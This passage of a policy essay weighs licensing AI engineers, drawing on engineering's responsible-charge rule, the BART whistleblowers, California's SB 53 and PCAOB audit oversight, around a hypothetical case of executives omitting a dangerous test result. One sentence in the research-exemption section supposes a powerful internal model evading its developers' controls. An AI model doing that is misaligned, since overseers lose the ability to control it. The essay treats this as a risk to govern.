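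In *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say*, the surgeon Dana Suskind (2025) proposed a "Hinton Oath", named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Engineers would promise, among other things, not to create tools that people cannot oversee, control or reverse. This is more specific than most of the ACM code. But unlike a license, the oath carries no penalty for engineers who break it. In McNamara and colleagues' experiment, developers made much the same choices whether or not they had seen the ACM code.

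It is less clear whether engineers would use the power. Sharma expects AI engineers to report colleagues who, for example, fail to check training data for privacy violations. But doctors seldom report one another, and medical boards rely mostly on complaints from the public. Users of an AI system are less able than patients to notice a fault. Sharma herself argues that people often cannot tell that AI has harmed them, so they are unlikely to complain to a tribunal.

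She acknowledges that medical discipline does not work well. She quotes descriptions of state boards as "understaffed, overworked and poorly funded" and of the public's view that professional discipline is "too slow, too secret, too soft, and too self-regulated". Her proposal therefore includes outside members, public money and a possible role for the FTC. The accounting profession has a similar arrangement, in which the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal financial regulator, enforces its standards.

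These remedies would probably help, but they make Sharma's argument depend on the government. She turned to the profession because she thought the government was too slow, too ignorant of AI and too easy for the industry to influence, yet she asks it to finance and supervise the board, prosecute misconduct and stop insurers from weakening the standards. If the FTC can do its part well, it could also punish deceptive safety reports without licensing. The plan still makes sense as a division of labour in which engineers write the rules and officials enforce them, but it needs a more capable government than the one she describes.

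### Who counts as an AI engineer

A licensing law has to define who needs a licence. Sharma would leave this to the board so that the definition could change with the technology. She is confident that training a model should require a licence, and thinks configuring a model probably should too. She leaves open whether people who compile the training data or test the finished model would need one. Academic researchers and volunteers on open-source projects would not, just as scientists who study new treatments in a laboratory do not need a licence to practise medicine.

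Two British writers, the barrister Jacob Turner and the policy specialist Tristan Goodman, proposed a broader rule in the Law Gazette, which they called "a code for coders". Their article appeared weeks after Britain hosted the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Like British financial regulation, the code would apply to people based on what they do, not their job titles. It would define an AI professional as "an individual who develops AI systems in the course of business", including salaried developers at non-profit companies. Regulators could fine these people or ban them from the industry. Turner and Goodman wrote that no country had yet proposed professionalising AI, and they wanted Britain to be the first.

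Mittelstadt would start by licensing a smaller group, such as people who build facial recognition for the police or other systems for the public sector. That makes licensing more manageable, but defining the group by how its systems are used fits frontier developers badly because they sell general-purpose models. The same model may write advertisements for one customer and screen benefit claims for another.

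The number of people who would need a licence depends heavily on the definition chosen. As an invented example, suppose a frontier developer has 4,000 employees. Of these, 300 design and run the training of models, 400 prepare data, 300 test models, 1,500 build the computing systems and products, and 1,500 work in sales, law, finance and so on. The table shows how many people would need a licence at this company and at five companies like it, and how many penalties to expect each year if the board disciplined engineers at the rate California disciplines doctors.

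| Who needs a licence | One company | Five companies | Penalties a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who train models | 300 | 1,500 | 4 |
| Also people who prepare data or test models | 1,000 | 5,000 | 13 |
| Everyone paid to develop AI systems | 2,500 | 12,500 | 33 |

Under the narrowest definition, neither the statistician nor the research lead in the running example would need a licence, since they test models and report on them. The board would therefore have no power over the people who handled the omitted result. The executives would not need a licence under any of the three definitions, unless the law also treated directing AI development as developing AI.

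Members of a very small profession also have trouble judging one another. A large state's medical board can easily find a specialist who has never met the accused doctor. If only 1,500 people train frontier models, all at five companies, almost every qualified judge will be a colleague or competitor of the accused. Engineers who have left the industry could help, and Sharma's board would include some. But she argues that experts who join the government soon fall behind unless they keep learning, and the same would be true of these former engineers.

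Money is less of a problem. California spends $380 on enforcement for each doctor's licence. Charging 1,500 engineers that amount would raise only $570,000 a year, but a $10,000 fee would raise $15 million. Top salaries in this field reach the high six figures, and employers would probably pay the fee anyway.

The broad definition avoids some of these difficulties, but it would reach far beyond the frontier, to banks, hospitals, retailers and small software firms. The United States has more than a million software developers, and if a tenth of them were paid to develop AI systems, the board would have 100,000 licensees, most of whom work on nothing very dangerous. A reader of Bruce Schneier's security blog asked whether an engineer would need a licence to design a filter for a motor if some academic had once called the technique AI. A board could exclude such cases, but doing so would take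 a lot of time.

Sharma's exemption for research is risky for frontier AI. A company may train a powerful model and use it internally before selling it. During that time, the model could evade its developers' controls, or a thief could steal it. If licensed practice starts with the commercial product, the people responsible for the model before then could claim the research exemption. The board would do better to exempt small academic projects than research in general.

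Open-source software raises a similar difficulty. Sharma suggests that the profession might one day forbid its members to release highly capable models openly, so Meta could not order its engineers to do so. But she would exempt volunteer open-source communities, even though a model they released would be just as dangerous.

### When the work moves to another country

Even a well-drafted American law would have trouble controlling models from other countries. In *Licensing AI Engineers* (Schneier on Security, 2024), Schneier wrote that he could see the proposal's appeal but that it had never seemed feasible to him. One of his readers pointed out that anybody can download a model from anywhere in the world and run it.

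The reach of a licensing law would depend on whether it regulated building AI or selling it. If it applied to people who build AI in the United States, a company could have unlicensed engineers in London or Toronto train a model on computers in Texas. Congress would have to say whether the engineers' location or the computers' location counted. Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba could keep selling to Americans without employing any licensed engineers.

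The narrow definition makes this easier to exploit. In the invented company, only 300 people train models, and a rich employer could relocate them or hire replacements abroad. Moving 2,500 people would be much more disruptive. Most engineers would not want to emigrate to avoid an exam, but the employer might need only a few dozen important ones to move.

The alternative is to regulate sales. A law could require a licensed engineer to sign the safety report for any model sold in the United States, wherever it was built, much as insurers need an actuary's signature. Foreign companies that wanted American customers would have to find an engineer willing to risk their licence by signing. The rule would do little about models that people can download for free, and nothing about models that a company uses only in its own offices abroad.

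Turner and Goodman saw less danger in going first. They argued in the Law Gazette that British lawyers, accountants and financial staff enjoy a good reputation abroad because regulators guarantee a minimum standard, and that Britain could likewise compete on the quality of its AI. This may be true for hospitals and banks, which have to justify what they buy, but it is less convincing for buyers who can compare models directly and choose the best performer. A licence is worth more in law because a foreign client finds it hard to judge a British lawyer's advice.

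### Whether the benefit exceeds the cost of restricting entry

Sharma accepts that some licensing is absurd. American cosmetologists, for example, need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. But she thinks critics generalise from extreme cases, and she quotes two scholars who find the case against licensing "not sufficiently theorized, justified, or empirically grounded". She adds that even the critics accept licences where customers cannot judge quality for themselves.

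Her reply to the critics is too quick. The unfavourable findings in the White House's 2015 review came from statistical comparisons, not horror stories. The concession about customers is fair, and the success of licensing midwives supports it, but she still has to show that AI is more like midwifery than house painting.

She offers little evidence of how large the benefit would be. She cites a European Parliament study estimating that new liability rules for AI would add €54.8 billion to the EU economy by encouraging research and development, or €498.3 billion including wider effects such as fewer accidents. Those figures concern liability rules, which a country can introduce without licensing anyone. Turner and Goodman say that the benefits of regulating AI professionals would outweigh the costs, but they give no figures.

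Sharma also argues that licences would increase competition. A licence belongs to the engineer, who could leave a large company, start a new one and show investors an official credential. She thinks licensing companies or models would instead entrench the dominant firms. But the obstacle to competing with frontier developers is money rather than credentials. Sharma herself cites an estimate that training one system could cost $500 million within a decade, and someone who can raise that much probably has a reputation already.

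Restricting entry would mostly hurt people and organisations other than frontier developers. AI engineers were already scarce when she wrote, and a licence would make them scarcer. A frontier developer could pay the higher salaries, but a small hospital might have to go without help with its scheduling software. Requiring an accredited AI degree would also exclude people who came to the field from physics, mathematics or philosophy, some of whom work on safety. An exam open to anyone would exclude fewer of them.

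Licensing would therefore make most sense for the small group of people who do the riskiest work, although they are also the hardest to judge independently and the easiest to move abroad. Even for them, entry requirements would probably achieve less than the power to remove someone, because frontier developers already hire very carefully for skill. New South Wales can ban an alternative therapist from practising even though the job has no entry exam. A similar power over AI engineers would let a regulator bar a research lead who knowingly hid a dangerous test result, without keeping competent newcomers out of the field.

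## Employed engineers and decisions made by the company

It would be unfair to bar a research lead for hiding a test result if the lead had no real choice. The argument for licensing AI engineers therefore assumes that an engineer inside a company could have decided differently. American engineering is a good test of that assumption because the states license individual engineers, but most engineers work for companies.

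### Responsible charge and the seal

A licensed engineer who completes the plans for a bridge stamps them with a personal seal and signs and dates them. The seal means that the engineer was in responsible charge of the work. NSPE's *Responsible Charge* defines this as "the direct control and personal supervision of engineering work", a definition taken from the model law that the states share. The Alabama Administrative Code adds legal responsibility and requires the engineer to have made the decisions on technical policy and design.

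According to NSPE, the engineer must be involved "from conception to completion", rather than only reading the finished plans, and may leave decisions only to people under their direction and authority. North Carolina's licensing board (NCBELS) likewise requires full professional knowledge of the work, according to its *Responsible Charge Rule Amendment Article* (2024). The board also removed the word "employee" from its rule, presumably because engineers now often supervise people who work for somebody else.

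Responsible charge directly addresses the fifth condition for enforcement, that the person who bears the sanction controlled the decision. The seal also gives the engineer the same kind of bargaining power that a signature gives an actuary. A city will usually refuse a building permit without sealed plans, so a developer who wants a cheaper, weaker beam has to find an engineer willing to risk their licence.

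### The industrial exemption

The great majority of American engineers have no licence, and so never use a seal, according to Design World, an engineering magazine. It attributes this to the "industrial exemption", a provision in state law that lets manufacturers' employees do engineering work without a licence. The provision's scope varies, and NSPE's *Professional Licensing Exemptions* counts exemptions of some kind in 53 states and territories, including the broad one in Texas.

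Bracken, an engineer writing for Florida's licensing board, traces the exemption to about 1940. Industrial firms and public utilities were worried by the spread of licensing laws, and asked only for their own employees to be exempted, not for the laws to be repealed. The usual justification is that the manufacturer is liable for defective products, so the public does not need to rely on the individual engineer.

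ASME (2014), the society of mechanical engineers, objected that state licensing rules differ so much that engineers would need several licences, with no additional benefit to the public. This is a good argument against separate state licences, but it has less force against a single federal licence like the one Sharma proposes.

NSPE, which represents licensed engineers, wants to abolish the exemptions. NSPE's *Licensure Exemptions* argues that somebody in the chain of decisions should have "a duty to safety that overrides all other considerations". Elsewhere, NSPE says that the exemption meant the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which exploded in 2010, did not need licensed engineers, and that non-engineers overruled engineering advice before the 1986 space shuttle Challenger disaster.

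The Challenger example suggests that a licence may not be enough. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the shuttle's boosters warned of the danger and argued against launching, but their managers overruled them. A licence would have given the engineers the authority to stop the launch only if it had needed their signature.

The Army Corps of Engineers and the Naval Facilities Engineering Command require licences for senior posts anyway, according to NSPE, but the vast majority of engineers in industry get no encouragement to obtain them. Like a manufacturer, an AI company sells a product that its own employees design, so even if a state declared that training a model was engineering, the exemption would probably excuse nearly everyone who does it.

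### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Sometimes outsiders only lack evidence of who did wrong, but in harder cases nobody broke a rule.

Suppose ten teams each build one part of a model's safeguards, and each part has a 1% chance of failing badly, the most that company policy allows for a team to sign off. If the failures are independent, and any one of them would cause serious harm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. An executive who would reject a risk that high might still approve the release after reading ten truthful reports that each part met the standard.

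The test result could also be omitted innocently. The statistician might put all three results in a sixty-page appendix. The research lead then asks a colleague to shorten the report, and the colleague keeps only what the company's template requires. The template was written before the biological-weapons test existed, so it doesn't require that result. An executive reads the short version, finds nothing wrong with it and approves it. Readers are as badly misled as in the original example, but a tribunal that questioned all four people would find no lie and perhaps no serious carelessness.

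Responsible charge can close some of these gaps because it makes checking the whole one person's job. If the lead had to compare the published report with a list of every test, the lead would have noticed the missing result or been at fault for not looking. The case of the ten teams is harder because someone would need to add up the risks and also have the authority to delay the release. Giving an employee the title without that authority would mainly give the company someone to blame.

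The involvement of many people does not excuse those who knew what was going on. In the original example, the executives and the lead all knew they were hiding a result, so each is responsible.

### Who the practitioner is when AI writes the code

AI now writes much of the software at the companies that develop it. A disciplinary tribunal cannot suspend a model's licence, so it would have to find a human practitioner to hold responsible. Whether there is a suitable one depends on how closely people direct the work.

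Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that some components of AI research were becoming automated but humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) gives the most useful number, the share of code changes at Google DeepMind that a person still had to steer or contribute to. Other figures for comparison appear in EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026), and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

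| Developer, 2026 | Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, October | Code changes that needed a human to steer or contribute | About 88% | Decrypt |
| Google, April | New code generated by AI, subject to engineers' approval | 75% | EconoTimes |
| Anthropic, October | Code in its programming tool, Claude Code, written by Claude | About 90% | InfoQ |
| Anthropic, September | AI research and development work that Claude "leads" | 26% | Campbell |
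| OpenAI, October | Research tasks of two to four hours that agents finished without human intervention | 46% | EconoTimes |

These figures measure different things, so they do not show which company has automated most. An engineer can steer a change without writing any of it. OpenAI's figure was only 23% in March, so any rule that assumes a particular amount of human involvement could soon be out of date. OpenAI's figure also varied by task, with agents succeeding an estimated 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

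An engineer who sets the task, corrects the AI along the way and tests the result could plausibly claim to be in responsible charge. If the rule for bridges applied, an engineer who only approves finished code could not claim this, because reviewing work after somebody else has prepared it does not count. At Google DeepMind, about 12% of changes apparently had no human steering.

A further difficulty is that Anthropic believes nobody keeps a complete mental model of Claude Code. InfoQ describes one proposed change that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. No one could honestly claim full professional knowledge of software built this way. The same was true of many large programs people wrote by hand, which is one reason engineering's rule has always fitted software badly.

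But the decisions that matter most for safety are still easy to attribute. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people at the company set research priorities and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems". In the case of the omitted test result, the lead is responsible even if an AI agent typed the report, because the lead either told the agent to remove the third result or should have noticed before publishing that it was missing.

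A sensible rule would therefore ask engineers to certify something narrower than a whole model. For example, if the company kept an honest list of its dangerous-capability tests, a named person could check in an afternoon that the report accounts for all of them, even if AI had written all the code.

### The BART engineers

A professional code can also protect the people it binds. An engineer who refuses an order can point to the code and say that the whole profession would refuse. In the 1970s, the case of three engineers at Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the new rail system around San Francisco, tested that protection.

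Holger Hjortsvang, a systems engineer, thought that nobody was properly overseeing the automatic train control. Starting in 1969, he sent his superiors five memos, and in one report he predicted that a failure would stop a train every three and a half hours. Max Blankenzee, a programmer who worked with him, was warned not to become a "troublemaker". Robert Bruder, an electrical engineer in another section, complained about sloppy testing, also without result. The engineer Stephen Unger gives the fullest account, in *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*.

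In November 1971 the three went in confidence to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board. According to Friedlander, a journalist who covered BART for an engineering magazine, Hjortsvang later called this a last-ditch attempt to get management's attention and said the worst outcome would be for Helix to go public. Helix told the press, and the board sided with management by a large majority. Within days BART had identified the engineers and dismissed them, without written reasons or an appeal.

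In October 1972, three weeks after BART began carrying passengers, a fault in the control system made a train speed up when it should have slowed down. The train overran Fremont station, and several people were injured. Later inquiries, including one by a panel of engineers for the state senate, broadly confirmed the three engineers' concerns.

Bruder, a licensed engineer, had phoned the president of the California Society of Professional Engineers before the board's vote. The society investigated and sent a critical report to the senate, but BART's managers refused to discuss the dismissals with it. Some of the society's officers, including the president who had first taken up the case, then accused the local chapter that had investigated BART of unethical conduct, citing a rule in the society's code against criticising other engineers. The society's board rejected the charge and commended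 the chapter, according to Unger's *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case*, but the society soon dropped the case, apparently under pressure from members who worked for the firms building BART.

*Ethical professionals without support* (Anderson, 1974) concluded that engineering societies as they then stood probably could not protect members who put public safety first. Anderson had led the society's investigation.

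The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) did more. In January 1975 it filed a brief in the three engineers' $885,000 lawsuit against BART. The IEEE took no side on the facts, but argued for the principle that every engineer's employment contract contains an implied term that the engineer will protect public safety. An employer who dismissed an engineer for doing so would then breach the contract.

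The court never ruled on this argument. BART soon offered a settlement, reportedly $75,000, less than a tenth of the claim. The engineers accepted because they were short of money and had weakened their case by falsely denying to management that they were Helix's source. Their careers took one to two years to recover.

Unger was on the engineers' side, and his 1973 article on the case prompted the IEEE to get involved. But BART refused to give him or anyone else its reasons, and the crash is strong evidence that the warnings were justified. Bruder's licence did not save his job, because the train control could go into service without his signature.

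From 1978, IEEE members could ask its conduct committee for help if an employer punished them for following the IEEE's principles. ETHW's *An Input to the Task Force Looking into IEEE Ethics*, a submission by a critic of IEEE policy, lists three major cases in which the IEEE helped. In all three, the employer had already dismissed the engineer. The IEEE's board later restricted such help.

Grace Pierce, a doctor at a drug company, objected to testing a medicine that contained saccharin, and left after the company took her off the project. In 1980, New Jersey's supreme court held in her case that employees could sue if they were dismissed for refusing to violate a clear mandate of public policy, and that a professional code might sometimes express such a mandate. Pierce still lost, because the judges found nothing in medical ethics that clearly prohibited the research. A vague code therefore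 gives employees little protection, and is also a poor basis for discipline. An appeal to "the public good" might well fail in court where an appeal to a rule against omitting test results would succeed.

### Discretion and whistleblowing

The ASA's instruction to lodge complaints discreetly applies to allegations of misconduct, which could ruin an innocent person if publicized. The ACM's allowance for whistleblowing covers risks from computer systems, which could hurt the public if kept quiet. A statistician could follow both rules by warning people that a model is dangerous without accusing anybody of misconduct. But in the case of the omitted test result, reporting either the danger or the misconduct reveals the other. The ACM's approach is better in such cases, because sending every complaint back to the institution doesn't work when its leaders are responsible.

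Discretion did not help the BART engineers either. They went quietly to a director, and they lost their jobs after he told the press.

The American Statistical Association asks employers for a workplace where practitioners can follow its guidelines "without being intimidated or coerced", and asks managers to convey ethical concerns fairly to an organisation's leaders. These are good rules, but the ASA cannot enforce them against a company, so an employee who is about to lose a job needs help from the law.

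### What the law protects

Most private employees in the United States work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. Whistleblower laws create exceptions, but they mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. Until recently, very little of what a frontier developer might do wrong was illegal.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism.

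The letter followed a dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. They also could not disclose that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned over safety, refused to sign and expected to give up shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and the clause should not have existed. OpenAI released most former employees from the promise.

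California passed the first law written for such cases, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It mostly covers what companies must publish, but it also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, and may not use a contract to prevent such reports. Roughly, a danger is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

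SB 53 covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not reports to journalists. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Staff outside safety work have a weaker claim under SB 53, but California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of a statute to the government.

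The European Union's whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. The AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the act, from August 2026 under the act's original timetable. The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, generally after the authorities have failed to act or if the danger is imminent.

In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. It would protect staff who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if nobody had broken a law, and employers could not make them waive that protection. It does not appear to have become law.

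Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), hoped that codes of conduct and whistleblowers could hold technology companies to account while legislators were reluctant to act. One of her examples was Christopher Wylie, who risked a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement when he exposed how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook data. His disclosures led to federal inquiries. But few people will take such a risk unless the law protects them, so whistleblowing also depends on legislators.

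### What the statistician can do

Suppose the statistician in the running example works in California and learns that the executives want the biological-weapons result removed.

The statistician could refuse to prepare the shortened table and insist on not being named in the report, because the ASA guidelines treat authorship and acknowledgement as possible signs of endorsement. California law protects employees who refuse to help break a statute, and SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But refusing would probably not change the report, because the research lead can delete a row from the table without help. The statistician might then be left out of later projects, and it would be hard to prove that this was a punishment.

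An internal report of the omission would be more useful if it reached directors who had not taken part in the decision. SB 53 helps because the company's regular updates to its directors and officers need not go to anyone accused in the report. The channel is anonymous, but the executives could probably guess who had made the report. If they asked, the statistician would do better to say nothing than to lie, given how much a false denial hurt the BART engineers.

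Reporting to the attorney general is the strongest option, and the law clearly covers it if assessing these risks is part of the statistician's job. Unlike the ACM, the attorney general can investigate the executives. Federal law also protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official to report a suspected violation of the law. The statistician should report the result and the decision to omit it, but leave out details that would help someone build a weapon.

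At that point, the statistician's career is at risk. A court can order a company to pay compensation, but this may take years, and the court cannot make other employers in a small industry want to hire a known whistleblower. Blankenzee accused BART's officials of warning prospective employers about him.

Resigning is the most straightforward way to avoid taking part, but it achieves little on its own. The statistician gives up a salary, unvested shares and access to the evidence, and the company can publish the same report a week later. SB 53 also less clearly protects someone who speaks out only after leaving. A statistician who has to resign would do better to report to the attorney general first.

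So the statistician and the lead could both have acted otherwise, and the law now makes doing so less dangerous than it was for the BART engineers. But neither could have stopped the publication by refusing, which weakens the case for making individual discipline the main safeguard.

### When everyone holds a licence

Supporters of licensing reply that a company can easily replace one employee who refuses to do the work, but not if everyone qualified to do it would lose their licence for it. Refusing is then less risky for the employee, because the employer would gain nothing by dismissing them. In *Should Exempted Engineers in Industry Be Expected to Protect the Public*, Elden went further and proposed abolishing the industrial exemption, licensing engineers in industry, and having state boards give legal support to those who risk dismissal for protecting the public.

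Collective refusal is less likely to work when more people could do the job, since the company needs only one who is willing. The table gives the chance that everybody refuses, assuming they decide independently.

| Chance that each person refuses | All of 3 people refuse | All of 20 people refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | About 1 in a million |
| 95% | 86% | 36% |
| 99% | 97% | 82% |

If a company could ask twenty people to sign, and a licence made each of them 95% likely to refuse independently, it would still find someone willing more often than not. In practice, people's decisions are not independent. They tend to refuse together if a rule clearly prohibits leaving out a test result, whereas a vague rule lets the company look for someone who interprets it generously. Collective refusal works best when the rule is clear and few people are entitled to sign, and insurance actuaries come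 close to meeting both conditions.

Employees without a licence have sometimes refused work collectively. In 2018 thousands of Google's staff protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew it. The Pentagon gave the work to other contractors, including Palantir. An industry-wide licence would have made that harder only if the licensing board had prohibited the work, and a government is unlikely to let a board forbid its own military projects.

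Collective refusal is also effective only when the company needs licensed people to do the work. An executive can delete a test result personally or tell an AI agent to do it, and agents are taking over more of the work that engineers might otherwise refuse to do. If the law required a licensed person to sign the safety report before release, executives would still have to persuade one to sign.

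## How professions discipline firms

When employees cannot stop a bad decision by refusing to carry it out, the alternative is to discipline the company. American auditing went furthest in doing this, after a scandal destroyed one of its five largest firms. British Columbia's engineering regulator has begun to regulate companies too, and public-opinion researchers try to discipline companies without any legal power. British financial regulators, by contrast, were already fining banks and then looked for a way to discipline executives.

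### Auditors who reviewed each other

An auditor checks a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they fairly describe its finances. Investors rely on that opinion, but the company chooses and pays the auditor. States license individual accountants, but a large audit takes a team, and the opinion carries the audit firm's name.

Until 2002 the accounting profession mostly supervised its own firms. From 1977 its professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, ran a scheme in which audit firms reviewed one another every three years. A Public Oversight Board monitored the scheme, but the profession funded the board, which could not punish firms. Deloitte's favourable review of its rival Arthur Andersen appeared around the start of 2002, a few weeks after Andersen's client Enron went bankrupt.

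Enron, an energy company, had used partnerships to hide its debts. It paid its auditor, Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit, so Andersen risked losing large fees by objecting. When investigators began looking into Enron, Andersen staff shredded Enron documents. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the firm stopped auditing listed companies that August, although most of its 28,000 American employees had never worked on Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury had received faulty instructions, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

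The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had fined Andersen $7 million in 2001 over its audits of another client, Waste Management. But the SEC acted after something had gone wrong, and neither it nor any other independent body regularly inspected audit firms' files.

### Registration and inspection

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). According to the PCAOB, Congress passed the act almost unanimously to restore trust in American capital markets. The board is a private non-profit corporation that gets its powers from the act and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Most of its money comes from fees on listed companies, so it does not depend on the audit firms it inspects for its funding.

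A firm must register with the PCAOB before it audits a company listed in the United States, wherever the firm is based. caalley's *Most PCAOB-registered firms don't do audits* (2026) reports that 863 of the 1,444 registered firms in 2025 did none of the audits that the board oversees.

The board inspects firms that audit at least 100 listed companies every year, and other firms at least once every three years. It is the only American regulator that has to publish a report on each inspection, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky and some at random. They then read the working papers, which are the auditors' record of what they checked.

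The most serious finding is a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it, though the accounts may still have been right. *PCAOB issues first enforcement order since January* (Ho, 2026) describes a typical failure at Zhen Hui, a small Hong Kong firm. Its auditors tested a client's revenue by tracing figures from the client's ledger to invoices the client had written itself. They had no evidence that the client had done the work or could collect the money. On all six audits in the case, the firm also skipped a required review, in which a second accountant checks the work and must approve the report before the client may use it.

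Inspectors also judge the firm's quality control, meaning how it trains staff, assigns work and catches mistakes. The act keeps these criticisms secret unless the firm fails to fix them within 12 months, as PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on KPMG. This gives firms a good reason to fix problems instead of disputing them, but their clients may never hear about a weakness that lasted most of a year.

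Some countries, including China until 2022, barred inspections by the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016), the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. He found that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weak financial controls.

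An inspector with the same powers at the AI company in the running example would find three results in the statistician's analysis but only two in the published report, so the omission could come to light without a complaint. But the PCAOB inspects the outside firm that checked the accounts, and nobody outside the AI company had checked its report. For the audited company, Sarbanes-Oxley instead requires the chief executive and the finance chief to personally certify the accounts.

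### A sudden improvement in the results

In August 2026 the PCAOB published its 2025 inspection results for the six largest firms. The table shows the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency, as reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
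| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The PCAOB inspected 64 audits from each of the Big Four and fewer than 30 from each of the other two firms. Because it mostly picks risky audits, the rates probably overstate how often audits in general fall short. Smaller firms tend to do worse. Across all inspected firms, the PCAOB reported a rate of 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024.

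EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog questions that explanation. Had the earlier trend continued, the Big Four's combined rate would have been between 14% and 17%, and the post puts the odds that chance explains the drop from 20% to 8% at about 1 in 14,000. It also notes that the board approved the four reports on dates up to nine weeks apart, whereas all four had the same date the year before. Under the act, a firm can challenge a draft report before publication, and the exchange stays secret. The post suggests that the board or the SEC may have removed findings that staff had proposed, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

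Luck is too unlikely to explain the improvement, but the cause could be better audits, softer inspection or the selection of less risky audits to inspect. BDO and Grant Thornton also improved a lot, which is some evidence that the regulator did not favour only the largest firms, though it may have become softer on all of them. The staff's draft findings would settle the question, and the post suggests that clients' audit committees and Congress should ask for them.

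### Fines, bans and a change of leadership

The PCAOB can fine or censure firms and individuals, order a firm to change its procedures, revoke its registration, and bar people from working for any registered firm. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* counts 27 firms and 12 individuals penalised in 2025 over the performance of audits.

| Penalties over audits, 2025 | Firms | Individuals |
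|---|---|---|
| Number penalised | 27 | 12 |
| Total fines | $17.2 million | $375,000 |
| Median fine | $175,000 | $29,000 |
| Largest fine | $3 million | $75,000 |

Almost one in five of these firms lost their registration, at least temporarily. The 27 firms are about 19 in every 1,000 registered, whereas California penalised 2.6 in every 1,000 doctors. This comparison makes the PCAOB look stricter than it is, because a firm may employ thousands of auditors and can be penalised for the conduct of any of them.

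The board fines firms more heavily for poor management than for a poor audit. The median fine was $500,000 when the only charge concerned quality control, and $60,000 when it concerned only the audit work. This may be partly because larger firms face quality-control charges. In 2024 the board imposed the largest fine in its history, $25 million, on KPMG's Dutch firm. Hundreds of staff had shared answers to compulsory training tests, and the firm had misled investigators about it. The board also fined the firm's former head of audit $150,000 and barred him for life. It took many people cheating to make the training worthless, and the firm's leaders could have stopped them.

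These sums are small for the largest firms. All the fines from 2002 to 2025 total $112 million, less than Deloitte's worldwide network earns on an average day. The publicity probably hurts a large firm more than the fine does, and losing its registration probably hurts a small firm more.

Three-quarters of the fines over audits date from Erica Williams's term as chair, from January 2022 to July 2025. The board completed 28 audit cases in 2025 before she left and five afterwards. It then posted no new disciplinary order between 13 January and 21 July 2026, when it revoked Zhen Hui's registration, barred its managing partner and fined the two a total of $60,000. Both can apply to return after two years.

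The slowdown had political causes. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC, under a chair nominated by President Trump, then replaced most of the board. The new PCAOB chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor (JD Supra, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*). The board cut its 2026 budget by 9% to $362.1 million and its members' pay by about half (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%*, 2025). It has approved a 2027 budget of $350 million, subject to the SEC's consent, and plans to concentrate enforcement on misconduct that causes financial damage (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026).

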